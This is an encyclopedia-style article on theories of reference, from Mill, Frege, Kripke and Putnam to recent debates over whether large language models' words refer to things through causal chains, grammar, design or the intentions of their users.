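# Whether AI systems refer to things directly or through stored descriptions

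## Referring to something by description and referring to it directly

Reference is the relation between a word, or an inner state such as a thought, and the thing it is about. When a historian writes that Aristotle taught Alexander the Great, the name "Aristotle" refers to one particular man, its referent. Philosophers have argued for more than a century over what makes the name refer to him. Some hold that it does so because he fits the information the historian has stored about him. Others hold that some relation, such as the history of the name's use, connects the name to him even when that information is sparse or wrong.

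The dispute began over human speakers. In recent years philosophers and computer scientists have extended it to large language models, which learn to produce text by training on large amounts of it; vision-language models, which also take in images; and agents that learn to act in real or simulated surroundings. A chatbot that writes about Aristotle has stored information about him but has never met him. The same is true of a historian, so theories of how names work for human speakers are also relevant to the chatbot.

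### Names as descriptions

In the nineteenth century, John Stuart Mill held that a name has a bearer but no descriptive meaning. The town of Dartmouth may have been named for its position at the mouth of the river Dart, but people could still properly call it Dartmouth if the river changed course. As the American philosopher Saul Kripke points out in *Naming and Necessity*, this view doesn't explain how a speaker's use of a name picks out one thing in the world.

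Descriptivism holds that a term refers to whatever fits the information its user associates with it. Philosophers usually trace the view to Gottlob Frege and Bertrand Russell, though Raatikainen, in *Theories of Reference*, notes some doubt about whether either man held it in quite this form. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reference* (2003) gives the example of a speaker, Fred, who associates "Aristotle" with the description "the last great philosopher of antiquity". On the descriptivist view, Fred refers to Aristotle if he thinks of Aristotle as the one and only last great philosopher of antiquity and Aristotle actually was that. If nobody fits the description, or several people fit it equally well, the name fails to refer when Fred uses it.

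The view also handles puzzles that are hard to explain on Mill's theory. "Hesperus" and "Phosphorus" both name the planet Venus, but people had to discover that Hesperus is Phosphorus. If the first name means the brightest star of the evening and the second the brightest star of the morning, they discovered that the same object fits both descriptions. Likewise, someone who asks whether Aristotle ever existed seems to be asking whether anyone did the things that people credit to him.

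Frege had already noticed a problem with tying a name to a single description. One person may think of Aristotle as Plato's pupil and another as Alexander's teacher, and a single speaker may know a dozen such facts without treating any of them as the definition. In the 1950s John Searle and Peter Strawson therefore replaced the single description with a cluster of descriptions. Roughly as Kripke states the theory, a speaker's name for something refers to the one object that has most of the properties the speaker believes it to have, with some properties possibly counting more than others. If no single object meets this condition, the name refers to nothing. Fred can now be wrong about a few things and still refer to Aristotle, as long as he is right about enough others.

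Descriptivists can claim that a description gives the meaning of a name, or make the weaker claim that it fixes which thing the name refers to. Some of Kripke's objections apply only to the stronger claim.

### Kripke's arguments

The modal argument concerns what might have happened. Aristotle might have died in infancy, and in that case, let us suppose, Plato would have been the last great philosopher of antiquity. Now take the sentence "Aristotle was fond of dogs" and ask whether it is true of that imagined history. If "Aristotle" simply meant "the last great philosopher of antiquity", the sentence would be true just in case Plato liked dogs. That seems plainly wrong, since the sentence is still about Aristotle. Kripke's term for an expression that picks out the same thing in every possible situation where that thing exists is "rigid designator". Lecture notes on the book, the University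 of Notre Dame's *Kripke's Naming and Necessity* (2011), set out the argument in three premises:

1. Everyday names, such as "Aristotle", are rigid.
2. Everyday descriptions, such as "the last great philosopher of antiquity", are not, since different people fit them in different possible histories.
3. Expressions that share a meaning must be alike in this respect: either both are rigid or neither is.

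So no ordinary name means the same as an ordinary description. A cluster of descriptions does not match a name's meaning either, because Aristotle might have done none of the things people remember him for.

A descriptivist can reply by adding "actual" to the description, so that "Aristotle" means "the actual last great philosopher of antiquity", which is rigid. But if the sun had contained one more molecule, Fred would surely still have believed that Aristotle was a philosopher. On the amended theory, that belief would have to be about our history rather than his, and it is hard to see how he could have formed it. Even if the modal argument succeeds, it refutes only the strong claim that a description gives the name's meaning. A description might still settle once, in the actual world, who Aristotle is.

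The argument from ignorance also counts against the weak claim. Many people who use the name "Feynman" can say only that he was "some physicist". Thousands of people fit that description, so descriptivism predicts that these speakers refer to nobody. Yet when one of them asks whether Feynman won a Nobel Prize, the question is about Richard Feynman, and the answer depends on what he did. Raatikainen cites the philosopher Michael Devitt's complaint that descriptivism puts "far too large an epistemic burden" on the users of a language.

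In other cases the speaker does have a description, but it fits the wrong person. Kripke observed that many people believed Einstein invented the atomic bomb. If that belief determined who they referred to by "Einstein", they would be referring to Robert Oppenheimer, or whoever best deserves the credit, and their remark "Einstein invented the bomb" would be true. But the remark is false, because it is about Einstein, who did not invent the bomb.

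Kripke's best-known version of this argument from error is an invented case. Many people have heard of Kurt Gödel only as the man who proved the incompleteness of arithmetic. Suppose that an obscure friend of his named Schmidt actually found the proof. In Dayley's retelling, in *By Gödel I Do Not Mean Schmidt*, Schmidt discusses it only with Gödel and then vanishes before he can show it to anyone else. Suppose also that Gödel takes the credit. Schmidt then fits the description "the discoverer of the incompleteness of arithmetic", so descriptivism implies that ordinary speakers have been referring to Schmidt whenever they said "Gödel". Kripke concludes that they have been referring to Gödel and believing something false about him.

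Edouard Machery, Ron Mallon, Shaun Nichols and Stephen Stich argued that speakers in Hong Kong do not share that verdict and take "Gödel" in such a story to refer to Schmidt. Stanley (2008), in *What Kripke Should have Said*, points out that the case is one of many empirical arguments that Kripke gave against the description theory, and that the others do not depend on a fiction. People really do use "Feynman" and "Einstein" in the ways Kripke describes. Stanley also notes that biblical scholars generally hold that Jonah was a real prophet while regarding nearly everything in the Book of Jonah as legend, which would make no sense if "Jonah" referred to whoever did most of what the book relates.

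Searle's answer to all these cases was to enlarge the stored information. Someone who knows next to nothing about Einstein still associates the name with "the individual whom others in my community call 'Einstein'", and that may be enough to pick him out. Kripke had a condition ready for such moves: the description must not itself lean on the notion of reference in a way that nobody can eliminate. A person who resolves to use "Glunk" for the man he calls "Glunk" has got nowhere. Searle's speaker does better than that, since the description passes the question to other people, but somebody's use must then have a referent on independent grounds. (More recent descriptivists write the causal history of the name into the description itself.)

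### Causal chains

In Kripke's alternative, a name begins with a baptism, in which someone gives a thing its name, usually in its presence. The people there use the name with others, who pass it on in turn, and it spreads "from link to link as if by a chain". A later speaker refers to Feynman because this causal chain of uses leads back to him, even if the speaker cannot describe him or recall where the name first came up. The chain is a direct relation, meaning that it fixes what the name refers to whether or not that thing fits a stored description.

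The word "causal" can mislead, because the theory does not hold that a name refers to whatever causes someone to say it. As Raatikainen remarks, a friend's question may cause someone to say "Aristotle". The theory also allows a description to be used when a name is introduced. In Kripke's example, the astronomer Urbain Le Verrier introduced "Neptune" for whatever planet was disturbing the orbit of Uranus, so a description determined what the name referred to at the baptism. Later users could pick up the name without learning that description.

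Kripke added the condition that a person who learns a name must intend to use it with the same reference as the person who passed it on. Someone who hears of Napoleon and decides to call a pet aardvark "Napoleon" has started a new chain. Devitt reads the condition as applying only when the speaker first learns the name, so later uses need no such intention. Raatikainen is inclined to require even less, perhaps only that the learner has not decided to use the name in a new way. How much intention is required matters a great deal for AI systems, because it is disputed whether they can intend anything.

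The simple picture has trouble explaining how a name's reference can change by accident. "Madagascar" once referred to part of the African mainland. Marco Polo, apparently intending to follow existing usage, misapplied it to the island, which now bears the name. Devitt's solution is that later encounters also help fix what a name refers to. People keep applying the name to a thing in front of them, and enough of these new groundings can shift its reference.

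The British philosopher Gareth Evans concluded instead that a name refers to the dominant causal source of the information its users associate with it. In his example, mathematicians find some remarkable proofs in an urn, with the name "Ibn Khan" at the bottom, and begin to say things like "Khan conjectured here that...". The name belonged to the scribe who copied the proofs. The chain leads back to the scribe, but the mathematicians seem to be talking about the author. On this view, the source of stored information helps determine what a name refers to, even if the information is inaccurate.

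### Twin Earth and deference to experts

Hilary Putnam (1973), in *Meaning and Reference*, argued for a parallel conclusion about words for substances. He imagined a planet, Twin Earth, exactly like Earth except that the liquid in its rivers and taps has a long chemical formula, abbreviated XYZ, instead of H2O. In ordinary conditions nobody can tell the two liquids apart, and Twin Earth's English speakers call theirs "water". In 1750, before anyone on either planet knew the chemistry, Oscar on Earth and his counterpart on Twin Earth could have had the same beliefs, feelings and inner monologue. Putnam held that Oscar's word "water" still applied to H2O and his counterpart's to XYZ, so what is in a speaker's head does not determine what the word applies to.

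The story has a well-known flaw. Human bodies are mostly water, so a perfect duplicate of Oscar could not live on a planet without any. Putnam's example of elms and beeches avoids this problem. He said that he could not tell the two trees apart and that his concepts of them were exactly the same, yet his word "elm" still applied to elms and his word "beech" to beeches. The difference comes from other people, through what Putnam called the division of linguistic labour. Some members of a community can recognise elms, or test whether a ring is really gold, and everyone else can use the words by relying on them. Putnam compared such words to a steamship, which takes a crew to operate, whereas philosophers had tended to think of words as being like a hammer, which one person can use alone.

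Most philosophers in the field now accept externalism, the view that reference depends partly on facts outside the user of a term. The philosopher Sarah Sawyer told the New Statesman (2025), "We're all externalists now," which slightly overstates the agreement, since some descriptivists have continued to answer Kripke.

### Singular thought and de re reports

The same contrast applies to thoughts. A detective who looks at a wound and thinks "whoever did this is left-handed" has a general thought, which is about whoever fits the description. If someone else had committed the crime, the same thought would have been about that person. A detective who watches a suspect sign a form and thinks "that man is left-handed" has a singular thought, which is about that particular man whatever else may be true of him.

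A report of what someone thinks can be ambiguous between the two. Consider "Ana believes that the treasurer is stealing". Suppose Ana has found that money is missing which only the treasurer could have taken, but has no idea who the treasurer is. The report is then true on its *de dicto* reading, on which the description "the treasurer" is part of what she believes. Suppose instead that Ana has seen Ben pocket the takings but does not know that he is the treasurer. The report is then true on its *de re* reading, on which Ana believes of a particular person, Ben, that he is stealing, and "the treasurer" is only the reporter's way of identifying him. The reporter could replace it with "Ben", or with another description of him such as "my neighbour", and the report would still be true on this reading.

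Sentences about possibility can have the same two readings. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Names* gives the example "The teacher of Plato and Xenophon might not have been human". This sounds true if it means that wolves might have raised Plato and Xenophon, and false if it means that Socrates, their actual teacher, might not have been human.

A *de re* report is weak evidence of singular thought, because the reporter chooses the words. Ben's lawyer might well tell him "Ana thinks you're stealing" when Ana knows only that money is missing from the accounts. Similarly, an engineer who says that a model "thinks Paris is in Italy" has not shown that the model has any special relation to Paris.

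### Three questions to keep apart

Evans also asked what makes it true that a person loves one identical twin and not the other. He wrote that it could not be "some specification blue printed in your mind". Suppose Tom loves Clara, and everything he could list about her, from her face to her temper, fits her twin Dora equally well. Tom's friend Sam has never met either sister and knows only that Tom is seeing someone named Clara.

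Tom's thoughts are about Clara because she is the person he met and has been having dinner with. Sam's are about her because he got the name from Tom. These connections, rather than a description, determine whom each man is thinking about.

Tom has a lot of descriptive information in his mind, and Sam has one line of it. Tom's descriptions fit two women, so they can't determine which one he is referring to. A psychologist who could read both minds would find descriptions in each and might conclude that both refer by description, which would be wrong about Tom.

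Tom and Sam differ in their access to Clara. Tom sees and hears her, while Sam has only heard about her from others. Sam's word "Clara" still refers to her, though most philosophers would deny that he is acquainted with her. Acquaintance is direct awareness of a thing, and some regard it as necessary for singular thought.

The answers can differ in this way for people, so they can also differ for machines. Evidence that a language model stores descriptions of Aristotle does not show that those descriptions determine what its word "Aristotle" refers to. Similarly, a causal chain from Aristotle to the model's output would not settle what happens inside the model, or whether the model has anything like Tom's access to Clara.

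### Inside a language model

Most language models are transformers, a type of neural network. A tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens, which may be whole words or fragments. GPT-4's tokenizer, for example, splits "metaphysics" into "met", "aph" and "ysics" (Millière and Buckner, 2024, *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*). The network turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and revises that vector layer by layer. At each layer, the attention mechanism mixes in information from other tokens, giving more weight to the relevant ones, so that the vector for "it" comes to reflect what "it" stands for in the sentence. An activation is the vector that the network computes at a given layer for a given input. The network uses the final activations to compute a probability for every possible next token, given all the tokens so far.

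In pretraining, developers adjust the strengths of the network's connections until it predicts the next token well across a corpus that often contains trillions of words. They then fine-tune it on example conversations and on answers that people have ranked, which turns a text-completer into a usable assistant.

Researchers study activations mainly with probes and interventions. Millière and Buckner (2026) explain the difference in *The Philosophy of Language Models* using grammatical number. After "The keys to the cabinet", a model should prefer "are" to "is". A probe is a simple classifier trained to predict a feature from the activations, in this case whether the subject is singular or plural. If the probe succeeds on new sentences, the activations carry that information, though the model may not use it. An intervention changes an activation while the model runs. When Karim Lasri and colleagues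 erased the information about number in 2022, the model got worse at verb agreement, which is good evidence that it had been relying on that information.

Probes and interventions both examine a model's internal state. If Putnam is right, two speakers can be in the same internal state and still differ in what their words refer to, so neither method can show on its own what determines a model's referents.

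## The view that a model's words inherit their referents from the history of the text

A language model learns the name "Aristotle" from the writings of people who were already using it to refer to Aristotle. On one view, that is enough for the model's own word "Aristotle" to refer to him, because the model extends the causal chain that runs from Aristotle to those writers. The model doesn't need to have stored an accurate description of him, so its word refers to him directly.

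The main reason to doubt this view is that a model trained only on text has encountered nothing but text. The computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller compared such a model to a highly intelligent octopus that learns English by eavesdropping on people on land. The octopus might learn to imitate everything they say about coconuts, but because it has never been on land, it could not connect the word "coconut" to a coconut. Bender and Koller were mainly asking whether a system could learn meanings this way. Others have gone further and concluded that the system's words are not about anything.

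### Ants, Luke and a language model

Mandelkern and Linzen (2024), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, argue that the further conclusion does not follow. They begin with a picnic where ants crawling through the sand happen to form a pattern that looks like "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete". Luke, who is taking a logic class, sends a text message with the same words. The ants have not said anything, but Luke has said something false, because Gödel, not the Italian mathematician Giuseppe Peano, proved that arithmetic is incomplete. For Luke to have said something false about Peano, his word "Peano" must refer to Peano.

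Mandelkern and Linzen argue that Luke's word would refer to Peano even if Luke knew almost nothing about him, so Luke's knowledge does not explain why his word refers and the ants' marks do not. Suppose Luke had never heard of Peano until he read a one-sentence article, "In 1931, Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete". His only substantive belief about Peano is now false, and it is true of Gödel instead. Even so, his message is a false statement about Peano, not a true one about Gödel. This is Kripke's argument from error, applied to a speaker with about as little stored information as possible.

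Luke could perhaps work out a little more, for example that Peano's contemporaries called him "Peano". Kripke had considered this kind of inference, and Mandelkern and Linzen adapt his answer. Both men might have gone by the name "Georg Kreisel" while they were alive and received their present names from later writers. Luke would then be wrong about this too, but he would still be referring to Peano. His word refers to Peano because of its history. The article's writer got the name from other people, in a line that leads back to Peano himself, and no such line connects Peano to the ants.

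A language model trained on the same article might produce the sentence "Peano proved the incompleteness of arithmetic". The model has never met Peano, could not pick him out and may have no beliefs about him. But Luke is in much the same position, and his word refers. The sceptic argued that a model receives only strings of symbols, and that strings alone do not determine what they refer to. Mandelkern and Linzen reply that people had already used the strings in the training data to refer to things. A later user does not have to know this history. Luke's word refers to Peano even though he wrongly assumes that it leads back to whoever found the proof.

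Whether the model refers to Peano then depends on whether its use of "Peano" continues that history in the right way. Mandelkern and Linzen think the initial evidence suggests it does, because chatbots take part in conversation much as other members of a speech community do. One might object that members must draw certain inferences, such as from "this is an elm" to "this is a tree", but language models are good at learning such connections between words. The objection that a speaker must intend to use a name as others use it is harder to answer. Mandelkern and Linzen point out that this intention can't be very demanding, since small children refer to people without any idea of a speech community. They leave open whether a model can have even an undemanding intention.

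Their last case is Izzy, a man who has lived since birth in a sensory deprivation chamber. His only contact with the world is a screen that shows him text and responds to his brainwaves. He gradually learns to use it and sends messages such as "Get me out of here!" and, eventually, "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete". They expect most people to say that Izzy has joined our speech community and is referring to Peano. If so, a speaker's words can refer even if text is his only contact with the world. But Izzy is human, and he presumably wants to get out and intends someone to read his messages. Someone who thinks that models have no intentions can therefore agree that Izzy refers to Peano but deny that a model does.

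### Words and speakers

Mandelkern and Linzen claim only that a popular argument against models' words referring fails. They do not claim to have proved that the words refer, and they set aside the question of whether a model itself refers to anything.

Philosophers distinguish what a word refers to from what a speaker refers to in using it. Suppose Luke sees a photograph of Gödel, mistakes him for Peano and says "Peano looks stern". The word "Peano" refers to Peano, as it does for everyone else, but Luke is using it to refer to Gödel. Similarly, when a model produces "Peano", the word might refer to Peano even if the model is not referring to anyone.

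Grindrod (2024), in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, argues that whether a model's output is meaningful depends on the conditions for words to have content. Many discussions instead apply the conditions philosophers have proposed for thoughts, and conclude that the output is meaningless if the model does not meet them. Words depend on a language that already exists, so a system might use them meaningfully without having thoughts about the things they stand for. The inheritance view, if correct, therefore does not show that a model has singular thoughts. The word "Peano" could refer directly to one particular man even if nothing in the model amounts to thinking about him.

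### Design in place of an intention

Kripke required a person who learns a name to intend to keep its reference. Mandelkern and Linzen do not say whether models can meet this condition, but Koch (2025), in *Babbling Stochastic Parrots?*, argues that models don't need to meet it. Koch assumes for the sake of argument that models have no mental states, and so no intentions, and tries to show that the names in their output refer anyway.

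The argument starts from the observation that people mostly use names automatically. Someone who mentions Barack Obama for the hundredth time does not form a new intention to use the name as others do. Koch concludes that once people have learned a name, it is enough that they do not intend to use it differently. A system without intentions trivially meets that requirement.

When a speaker first picks up a name, something must tie their future uses of it to the uses that came before. In people, an intention can do this. It has to be the *de dicto* intention to use "Obama" for whichever person others use it for, because someone new to the name may have no idea who Obama is and so can't form an intention about him in particular.

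Koch argues that a model's design can take the place of the intention Kripke requires. Developers build language models to use words as they are used in the training text, and pretraining adjusts a model until it does. Kripke introduced his condition to exclude cases like that of the aardvark called Napoleon. Requiring an intention excludes such cases, but so does building a system that can't give a name a new referent on its own. Koch accepts that this is a contingent fact about today's models. Somebody could train a system to depart from human usage, and then its names would not inherit their reference.

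A model can also pick up a name during a conversation. If a user mentions a cousin called Petra and the chatbot then talks about Petra, the chain runs through the user's message. Unless developers later train on that conversation, the link lasts only as long as the chat.

Koch argues that the conclusion does not depend on accepting Kripke's version of the causal theory. Evans's version appeals to the source of the information that people associate with a name. Evans had human beliefs in mind, but information can also be stored in a notebook or on a server. Koch suggests that the model's counterpart is statistical data about the words that surround the name in the training text. The name then refers to the dominant source of the information that the human writers associated with it. Koch takes this strategy from the philosophers Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever, who propose stripping theories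 of reference of the features they have only because philosophers were writing about human beings.

The two versions can assign different referents to the same name. Suppose thousands of web pages discuss the proofs from Evans's urn under the name "Ibn Khan", which belonged to the scribe who copied them. In a model trained on those pages, "Ibn Khan" would refer to the scribe on Kripke's version and to the unknown mathematician on Evans's. The mathematician also fits the model's stored information, but that fit doesn't determine the referent on either version. On Evans's version, the name refers to the mathematician because the information came from the mathematician, whether or not it is accurate.

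The argument also extends beyond names of people. Kripke thought that words such as "gold" and "tiger" were first applied to samples and referred to everything of the same kind, and that people then passed these words along as they do names. Koch follows other philosophers in treating words for social kinds, such as "money", in the same way. A model could inherit the referents of all these words.

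In *Large Language Models and the Varieties of Meaning*, the philosopher Mitchell Green (2025) rejects the claim that models use words in "just the same way" as the texts they learned from. He points out that models build vectors out of statistics about word sequences, and people don't appear to learn to talk that way. Models also can't do everything with words that the writers could, such as reporting that a beach ball is red while looking at it, apologising or giving a warning.

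Koch, in *What does it take to establish reference in LLMs?* (2025), replies that the claim is about whether a model carries on the existing practice of using a name, not about its psychology. A model may do this by very different means from a person, just as a person who was unable to apologise could still refer to Obama. This reply seems right, because the causal theory never required speakers to recognise the bearer of a name or to process language in any particular way. A more serious question is whether producing the same word in similar surroundings is enough to carry on a practice. Several of Koch's other critics think it isn't.

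### Whether a word's history is enough

The philosopher Gary Ostertag argues in *Language Models and Externalism* (2025) that a word's natural history does not generally explain what it refers to, even for human speakers. His argument relies on the idea that a "why" question always asks why one thing is so rather than another, so a good answer must cite a difference between the two.

Ostertag uses paresis as an example. Only people with untreated syphilis develop it, and only about one in ten of them do. Suppose John has paresis and José and Maryan do not. If John was the only one with untreated syphilis, that explains why he developed paresis and they didn't. But if José had also had untreated syphilis, John's syphilis would not explain why John developed paresis and José didn't.

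The history of the word "water" explains why it refers to H2O rather than XYZ on Earth, because people there have had dealings with H2O and none with XYZ. But it does not explain why the word refers to H2O rather than to oxygen. Every glass, river and lake of H2O contains oxygen, so the word's history leads back to both. Adding details about the original baptism does not help, since oxygen was there too. Names raise the same difficulty, because a chain that leads back to Peano also leads back to his head.

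Ostertag doubts that deference to experts can settle what "water" refers to. Chemists might apply the word only to pure H2O and never to pure oxygen, and everyone else might defer to them. But chemists also ask for glasses of drinking water, which is not pure. Their use varies even in the laboratory. A chemist who wants a warm water bath will accept ordinary water, while one running an isotope-sensitive experiment will not. The community would have to defer to exactly the right uses, and Ostertag sees no way to explain how it does this without bringing back the beliefs and abilities that the simple appeal to history was supposed to replace.

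This shows that bare causal history cannot select a referent, but it is less clear that this creates a special problem for models. English speakers refer to H2O with "water", so something about them must rule out oxygen, whether it is their intentions, their interests or the way they apply the word. Koch distinguishes fixing a word's reference from transmitting it, and Ostertag's puzzle is about fixing it. If people have already settled that "water" stands for H2O, a model only needs to take over the word with that referent.

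Ostertag also points out that Kripke described the links in the chain of transmission in terms of intentions and usually avoided causal language. On this reading, a use of "Nixon" refers to Nixon partly because the speaker intends it to refer to the same person as earlier uses did. Ostertag accepts that nothing in principle would prevent models' words from referring if models could have such intentions, or if reference did not require deference to other people's usage, but doubts that either condition holds. Koch's proposal is in effect an argument for the second condition, since it keeps the continuity that deference provides but does not require the intention.

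### Grammar instead of a causal chain

Green agrees with Koch that models' words refer but thinks there is a simpler way to show it. The philosopher J. L. Austin used the term "phatic act" for uttering words as parts of a language with a certain vocabulary and grammar. Green's example is someone who says "Mbwa anabweka", Swahili for "the dog barks", without knowing what it means. If the speaker is sensitive to the first word being a noun and the second a verb, this is a phatic act. The words keep their usual meaning, and "mbwa" refers to dogs. Dust that settled in the shape of the same letters would not form words, because grammar would have played no part in producing the pattern.

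Because language models are highly sensitive to grammar, Green concludes that they perform phatic acts and that their words therefore have their standard meanings. Unlike the causal theory, this account also covers words such as "not" and "all", which nobody introduced by pointing at samples.

Koch answers that phatic acts require intentions after all. Someone whose cough sounds exactly like "go" has not said "go", however good their grammar is. Austin's definition requires the speaker to utter the words "as belonging to" a vocabulary, and Koch and others take this to mean that the speaker intends them to belong to it. This would remove the advantage of the simpler route, since Green, like Koch, doesn't want the argument to depend on models having intentions.

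Koch also offers a counterexample in which a competent English speaker makes up a name at random, "Buguhajorishka", and somebody the speaker has never heard of happens to have that name. The speaker has used the name grammatically, but has surely not referred to that person. Green could reply that a made-up sound does not yet belong to any vocabulary the speaker has learned. But saying which vocabulary it belongs to, and whose name it is in that vocabulary, requires describing how the speaker got the word. Sensitivity to grammar can show that a system is using "Peano" as a name, but not that the name is Peano's. For names, Green's account seems to need a causal chain or something very like one.

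### Meaning without intentions

In *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) reject both accounts. They argue that an expression has a meaning on a particular occasion only if its user has suitable intentions, and that language models lack them.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye's main example is the sentence "A bat is stuck in the window". A speaker named Sita sees something in the window and takes it for a flying mammal. It is a cricket bat, which is obvious to everybody else, so her listeners suppose that she means a cricket bat. Hattiangadi and Schoubye expect most people to say that her statement is false. If they are right, Sita's intention determines what her word "bat" refers to, even when every listener has good reason to interpret it otherwise. English speakers have long used "bat" for both animals and sports equipment, so the history of the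 word doesn't determine which one she means.

They then argue more generally that any string of letters could belong to countless possible languages, and that it means something only relative to the conventions of one of them. "There is something in the boot" is about footwear in Canada but may be about a car's luggage compartment in Britain. Something has to connect the speaker's words to one set of conventions, and they think only the speaker's beliefs and intentions could do this.

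Sita has one concept for the animal and another for the piece of equipment. For Hattiangadi and Schoubye, she needs only the animal concept to lead her to speak in order to have an implicit intention, and she doesn't have to reflect on conventions. In the same way, a student who reads about Peano on a web page acquires a concept of Peano, which explains why she later uses the name. If she also gave the name to a pet aardvark, a second concept would explain her uses of it for the pet.

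They give several reasons to think that models lack even this. A tokenizer splits text without regard to meaning, so both senses of "bat" get the same number and therefore the same vector. The same kind of network can process amino acid sequences, and they see nothing in it that would register that its input is language. Developers train a model only to predict tokens, so any implicit beliefs it may have are about which tokens tend to follow which.

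The point about "bat" is true only of the vector that enters the network. At each later layer, attention mixes in information from the surrounding words. Mandelkern and Linzen cite a 2019 study of BERT, an early transformer, in which Andy Coenen and colleagues found that the vectors for an ambiguous word clustered by sense. Mandelkern and Linzen make the same point about output with the sentence "Kim won't eat the kiwi." If the model is using "kiwi" for the bird, it should also give a higher probability to other birds in that position.

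So a model can have one internal state when "bat" means the animal and another when it means the equipment, and the difference can affect what the model produces next. This is close to what Hattiangadi and Schoubye require of Sita. They could reply that the clusters reflect only differences in the neighbouring words, whereas Sita's concept is about an animal. But the disagreement would then be about what gives an internal state its content, rather than about ambiguity, and a theory of how words pass from one user to another does not answer that question.

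Names that many people share raise a similar problem. Hattiangadi and Schoubye consider "Muhammad", a name whose training data may have no single dominant source. If there is one, it might be the boxer Muhammad Ali, and then a chatbot that tells another Muhammad his credit score would absurdly be referring to the boxer. Green's example is "Aristotle", which could refer to the philosopher or to the shipping magnate Aristotle Onassis. Green suggests that the context will usually settle which man is meant, as when the model goes on to discuss the doctrine of the four causes. In the remaining cases there may be no fact about which man the name refers to, but people sometimes produce ambiguous sentences too.

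An example in the philosopher Samuel Wheeler's *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* (2025) suggests a better answer to the case of the credit score. Wheeler imagines that he and his son, also called Samuel, share an email account, and that a bank's computer sends each of them messages addressed to "Samuel". Nobody at the bank is thinking of either man, yet each message is about the man whose form supplied the name. In the same way, the chatbot gets the customer's name from that customer's record. Who this use of "Muhammad" refers to depends on where the chatbot got the name on this occasion, not on which Muhammad appears most often in the training data. This answer is consistent with the causal theory as long as the theory traces individual uses of a name rather than assigning one source to each string of letters.

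### Copying and rearranging

Some philosophers accept that models have no intentions but hold that their output can still derive meaning from human text. Hattiangadi and Schoubye attribute this view to Jessica Pepp, and to Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald. In *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, Lederman and Mahowald (2024) examine what they call "bibliotechnism", the idea that a language model is a cultural technology like a photocopier or a printing press, which transmits content that people have created. A photocopy of Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring* means what Carson's text means, even though the photocopier had no intentions.

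Unlike a photocopier, a model produces sentences that nobody has written before. Lederman and Mahowald argue that these sentences too may be meaningful in a derivative way, because their content depends on the content of the original human text. In Mandelkern and Linzen's summary of the position, models are not members of our speech community, but their words refer because the models are causally sensitive to whether their data are intelligible. A text is intelligible if somebody could understand it by following the conventions of the language.

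Hattiangadi and Schoubye object that a model is sensitive only to features that correlate with intelligibility. A community could write the same strings as English speakers but mean wildly different things by them. Its language, English*, would have the same grammar as English, and its texts would have the same statistics. Developers in that community would end up with the same model as developers working with English, and it would give the same output to every prompt. So what the writers meant makes no difference to how the model works.

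This is a convincing point about what happens inside the model, but a much weaker argument against inheritance. The two models would be like Oscar and his counterpart on Twin Earth, who are alike internally but refer to different liquids. A defender of the inheritance view would expect the first model's words to refer to what English speakers refer to, and the second's to what speakers of English* refer to, because that is where each model's words came from. Luke's word "Peano" likewise refers to Peano because of facts that make no difference to what goes on in his head.

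Hattiangadi and Schoubye say that output with no meaning can still be useful because readers interpret it by pretending that a competent speaker wrote it. When someone asks whether any mammals can fly and a chatbot answers that a bat can, the reader takes "bat" to stand for the animal because that makes the answer relevant and informative. This explains how people can learn from such text, but it doesn't favour their view over the inheritance view, since readers also have to work out what a human writer meant by "bat".

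### The designers' intentions

Wheeler thinks that models' sentences can be true or false, but denies that models join causal chains. In Wheeler's view, training uses internet posts only as data about which words tend to follow which, so what the posts' writers were referring to is irrelevant. Similarly, if a researcher counted how often the word "and" occurs in philosophy books, what Kant was trying to say in one of them would be irrelevant to the count.

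Wheeler argues that a system's output is meaningful because of the purpose for which people designed the system. A thermostat that displays "The temperature is 70.3 F" displays a truth, although it has no intentions, because its designers made it to do that. The designers of a chatbot meant it to give true and relevant answers, and they largely succeeded. Wheeler also imagines a duplicate of a language model that came into existence by accident, without designers or any human text. Its output would look the same as the original's, but none of it would be true.

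Wheeler's position resembles Koch's in that both use the design of the system to make up for intentions that the model lacks. They disagree about whether the design connects the model to existing chains or replaces them. Wheeler's comparison with counting is not decisive, since Koch can repeat the reply to Green that it does not matter that the process is statistical if it reliably carries on people's use of "Peano". Wheeler also has to explain how the account works for names, since a chatbot's designers have never heard of most of the people it mentions. Their general intention that it should answer truthfully can apply to a sentence about Peano only if something has already settled who Peano is, and the obvious candidate is how the people who wrote the training text used the name.

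Some of Wheeler's evidence is also weak. To support the claim that training does not secure continuity of reference, Wheeler cites ChatGPT's answers to questions about how it works. In one answer Wheeler prints, ChatGPT attributes its self-descriptions to public documents, not to any view of its own internal states. Such answers may accurately describe how developers train a model, but they can't settle whether that training preserves reference, which is the point philosophers dispute.

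Wheeler also suggests that a model treats names more or less as descriptions, so Searle's theory would be roughly correct for models although it is wrong for people. These descriptions can be very detailed, and they let the model tell apart the different bearers of a name such as "Tom Jones".

This may be a fair account of how a model keeps track of people. But as the case of the twins showed, someone can have many descriptions in mind that don't determine whom a name refers to. If descriptions determined reference here, a model whose only information about Peano came from Luke's article would use "Peano" to refer to Gödel. Wheeler's own theory seems to count against that result, since the designers presumably want the model to use "Peano" for Peano, even when it has false information about him.

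### New names

Inheritance can't explain how a newly invented name refers, because the name has no earlier users from whom the model could have taken it. Lederman and Mahowald call this the novel reference problem. A new sentence about Peano does not raise it, because its words are old. In one of their examples, a language model makes a drawing out of keyboard characters and names its parts. Those parts did not exist until the model produced them, so no training text could have referred to them.

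Kripke allowed two ways to introduce a name, pointing and describing. Koch holds that a language model can't name things by pointing, because it has no direct contact with the world. It could still introduce a name by giving a description, as Le Verrier did with "Neptune", and its users could then pick up the name and pass it on.

Grindrod finds a related limit in a later theory of Evans's. Among the people who use a name, Evans distinguishes producers, who deal with its bearer directly and can add new information about it, from consumers, who depend on the producers. Grindrod concludes that a model can use names meaningfully but can't be a producer.

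The drawing is a difficult case for both claims. Suppose a model draws a house out of slashes and underscores and names the left-hand window "Otto". On Koch's account, the description "the left-hand window" fixes what "Otto" refers to. But the reason for thinking a model must use a description was that it has no contact with the things it talks about, and the model does have contact with the characters in its drawing. It produced them, and it processes them again as part of the text whenever it computes the next token.

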